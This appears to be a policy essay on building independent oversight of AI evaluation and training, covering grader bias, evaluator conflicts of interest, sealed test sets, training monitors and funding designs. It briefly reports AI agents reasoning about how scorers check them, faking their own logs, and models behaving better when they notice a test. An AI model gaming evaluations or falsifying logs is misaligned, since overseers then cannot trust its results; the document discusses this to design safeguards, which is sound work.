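Suppose the training reward scores 100 bad answers as good. An outside grader that normally catches 90% of bad answers will catch about 90 of them if its errors are unrelated to the reward's. If it also overrates long, confident answers, as the reward does, it may catch only 40. Its accuracy on an ordinary test would not reveal this problem.

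*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that a language model often does the scoring in automated evaluations. Using a different company's model as the grader is not enough, because leading models share many of their errors. Evaluators should therefore test the grader on answers that the training reward rated highly, and have experts check a random selection of those answers.

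#### Scarce experts

Human graders may make different mistakes, but Kalkar and colleagues report that qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with AI companies' own staff. They also cite a warning about an ideological "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share friends and views about AI's risks. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) similarly criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, because the same names recur on its members' boards. For example, one METR board member used to advise Transluce.

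The AI Evaluator Forum letter recommends that each company use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This helps less if the evaluators all have the same background, for the same reason that extra AI judges add little.

The shortage is mainly of people who can examine how a company trains and monitors a model. Many more people can judge what the model produces. Doctors can mark medical advice and maintainers can review code, as in the studies described earlier, without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Separating the two jobs would ease the shortage and bring in people from outside the small field of AI safety. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators form consortia for this purpose and would license each one only for particular kinds of work.

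### Tests and verdicts kept out of training

Medicine is only a partial guide for AI evaluation. Monitoring committees in drug trials hide interim results from the sponsor, but AI evaluators would also have to consider that the system they are testing could learn from the results.

AI evaluators also need privacy from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators lack privacy. A developer that hosts the model can usually record every question sent to it. One solution is to run the model in a secure environment where the developer cannot read the questions and the evaluator cannot copy the model.

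The number of retests also needs a limit. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer may try ten times with fresh questions, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A sensible rule would set the number of attempts beforehand and require publication of how many the developer used.

Developers still need feedback to fix real faults. The evaluator can write two sets of questions on the same subject, release the first after the test and keep the second sealed. The developer then repairs the model using the first set, and the evaluator uses the second to check whether the repair works on questions the developer has not seen. Kalkar and colleagues also want the retest to check that the repair has not broken anything else. The sealed questions become less useful as they are reused, so someone has to keep paying experts to write new ones.

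#### Models that notice tests

Sealed questions do not help if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. This risk is more than theoretical, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned at length about how a scorer might check their work. More realistic tests may help, but evaluators cannot be sure that a model took them for ordinary work.

Random samples of ordinary use provide a better check because nobody has staged them. If misconduct is much more common there than in similar tests, the tests are missing something. This is another reason to insist on access to all cases. The comparison cannot cover dangerous tasks that occur only in tests.

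### A body that watches training and can call a halt

A monitoring committee for AI training would see the reward and a separate measure of quality at each checkpoint. In the medical training run described earlier, the committee would have had grounds to stop the run once the score on doctors' criteria began to fall.

The committee's charter should fix the stopping rule in advance, for example to stop the run if the separate score falls at three consecutive checkpoints. A loose rule would raise too many false alarms. If a healthy run had an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm at each of 18 checkpoints, about 60% of healthy runs would trigger at least one. The committee should tell the company only whether to continue, because detailed scores would help the company train towards the committee's measure. A different group should do the final evaluation.

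Kalkar and colleagues would evaluate models before release and again in use, but their design includes no such monitor during training. They treat evaluators' findings as evidence and leave regulators, courts and customers to decide how to act on them. A monitor that can only recommend a halt would still match the medical committee. AI evaluation lacks a regulator who can ask to see that advice before the product goes on sale.

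The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to let embedded evaluators speak to the board promptly and without filtering. Evaluators could then warn people who can stop a training run, but the company would still make the decision.

#### Speed of release

Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, and they want evaluators to reassess each new version. At that rate, Apollo's planned four months at OpenAI would span about two releases.

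Starting earlier would help, because an evaluator who has written the plan and the questions before training ends needs less time afterwards. Brundage and colleagues also propose periodic deep audits of slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions. New releases and serious incidents would trigger shorter reviews, and software would continuously monitor the parts that change quickly. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they no longer apply.

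A European technical specification uses a similar approach. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes how a model update or a fall in performance can trigger a new cycle of automated checks against set thresholds. Outside auditors can review the results. However, fixed thresholds are proxies that a developer can learn to satisfy, so they cannot replace occasional judgement of new cases.

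### Raw records for reanalysis

Duke's reassessment of RECORD was possible because the trial's records still existed. The equivalent records for an AI evaluation are every prompt and output, the model and harness versions, each grader's verdict, and all the runs the evaluator discarded. With these, another group can apply a different rule on cheating or replace a faulty answer key without rerunning the model.

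Someone also has to keep a copy of the model so that later investigators can query it. Agents should not be able to edit their own logs, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack practised faking theirs.

Kalkar and colleagues would give the full record to the company and to the body that oversees evaluators. If either side disputed a finding, a second set of evaluators would review it, funded by a reserve that neither the company nor the first evaluator could block. A review that relied only on the original file would have the same limitation as Duke's, so the reserve could also pay for new tests.

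### Selection and payment outside the developer's control

AI companies that choose their own evaluators can shop around for lenient ones. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top credit rating from one agency could go to another. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard contracts that prevent shopping around. The two main payment designs both put a fund between the company and the evaluator.

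*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each large developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. In 2025 that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Contributions would be voluntary at first, so a company unhappy with its assessors could stop paying.

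Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory by law:

1. Companies pay fees in advance, based on the expected work.
2. Licensed evaluators bid for each job by submitting their plans.
3. A committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure, then compares the cost of the rest. It can rotate jobs among qualified bidders.
4. The company may object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but cannot pick a replacement.
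5. The fund pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.
6. A licensing body reviews some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that attract credible complaints. It can revoke a licence.

Kalkar and colleagues also want to bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as US law bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. They cite the fees drug companies pay the FDA as a precedent for compulsory payment.

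The design reproduces most of the Gujarat reform but omits its bonus for accurate readings. Kalkar and colleagues rule out extra pay for finding more failures, which is sensible because such pay would encourage evaluators to exaggerate. But a bonus for correctly classifying planted cases would reward evaluators both for identifying real failures and for not reporting false ones.

Most of the institutions in this design don't exist yet, and a fund's administrators could develop loyalties of their own. AI evaluators also often lack the trusted second measurement that the Gujarat reform relied on.

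#### AEF-1 and its gaps

Even a neutral fund has to decide who counts as independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires at a minimum that the developer not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. According to Kalkar and colleagues, people should not take part if they or their immediate family own shares in the evaluated company. METR and Transluce are among the early adopters of AEF-1.

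In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left or are hoping for a job there. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the checklist answer was a literally true "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company at the time.

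Medical research and scientific publishing have stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart associations count ties to the maker of a competing product, and they let experts with such ties discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose shares held in them by a competitor of the company they assess, but does not forbid such holdings. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

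Adding a look-back period to the checklist would take almost no effort. Brundage and colleagues go further and want a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. A waiting period would shrink the already small pool of experts, so it makes most sense for the people who decide the verdict. A former employee could still explain the company's systems to the people deciding, as the heart associations' rule allows.

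Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Disclosure alone will not remove this leverage, but a company has much less of it if a fund assigns the evaluators and the law requires access.

### A right to publish

The medical model here is the monitoring board of AstraZeneca's vaccine trial, which could complain to the government as well as to the company.

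Under the AI Evaluator Forum letter, evaluators could publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. Companies could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report.

Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing less. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits, and combined findings from many evaluations. The licensing body would always receive the full report, and regulators or courts would get it if the company had to correct something. This is closer to how a regulator handles a drug company's confidential data. However, their proposal relies on the licensing body to notice mistakes that any researcher could find under the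 letter's approach.

An outside authority could hold the full report from the first day, and the public version could follow once the redaction period ends. The company should be able to correct factual errors in either version, but not change the conclusions. The evaluator should publish its findings even if the company doesn't release the model, since an unreleased model can still cause harm inside the company.

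### What developers can do themselves

In-house evaluators can test a model every day, see all its records and fix a fault within hours, without negotiating access. A better grader reduced exploitation in the rubric experiment before any outsider intervened, and OpenAI's own reviews exposed many of the faults in two popular coding benchmarks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry association, describes outside assessments as a complement to companies' own work. These assessments can confirm a company's results, test them with different methods or add missing expertise. Kalkar and colleagues accept that internal testing is sometimes enough, depending on how people will use the system.

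A company could meet the first five requirements largely with its own staff. One team could register the criteria and keep the sealed questions, and blinded graders could judge a random sample of all cases. Blinding would make up for the graders' ties to the organisation, as it did in the neoGASTRIC trial. The company would bear most of the cost, but it would also learn sooner when its training was going wrong.

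Outsiders would still have to check that the company followed its own rules, because it could quietly drop them when a release was at stake. They could re-check a random sample of the work, as the colleges did in Gujarat, instead of repeating all of it.
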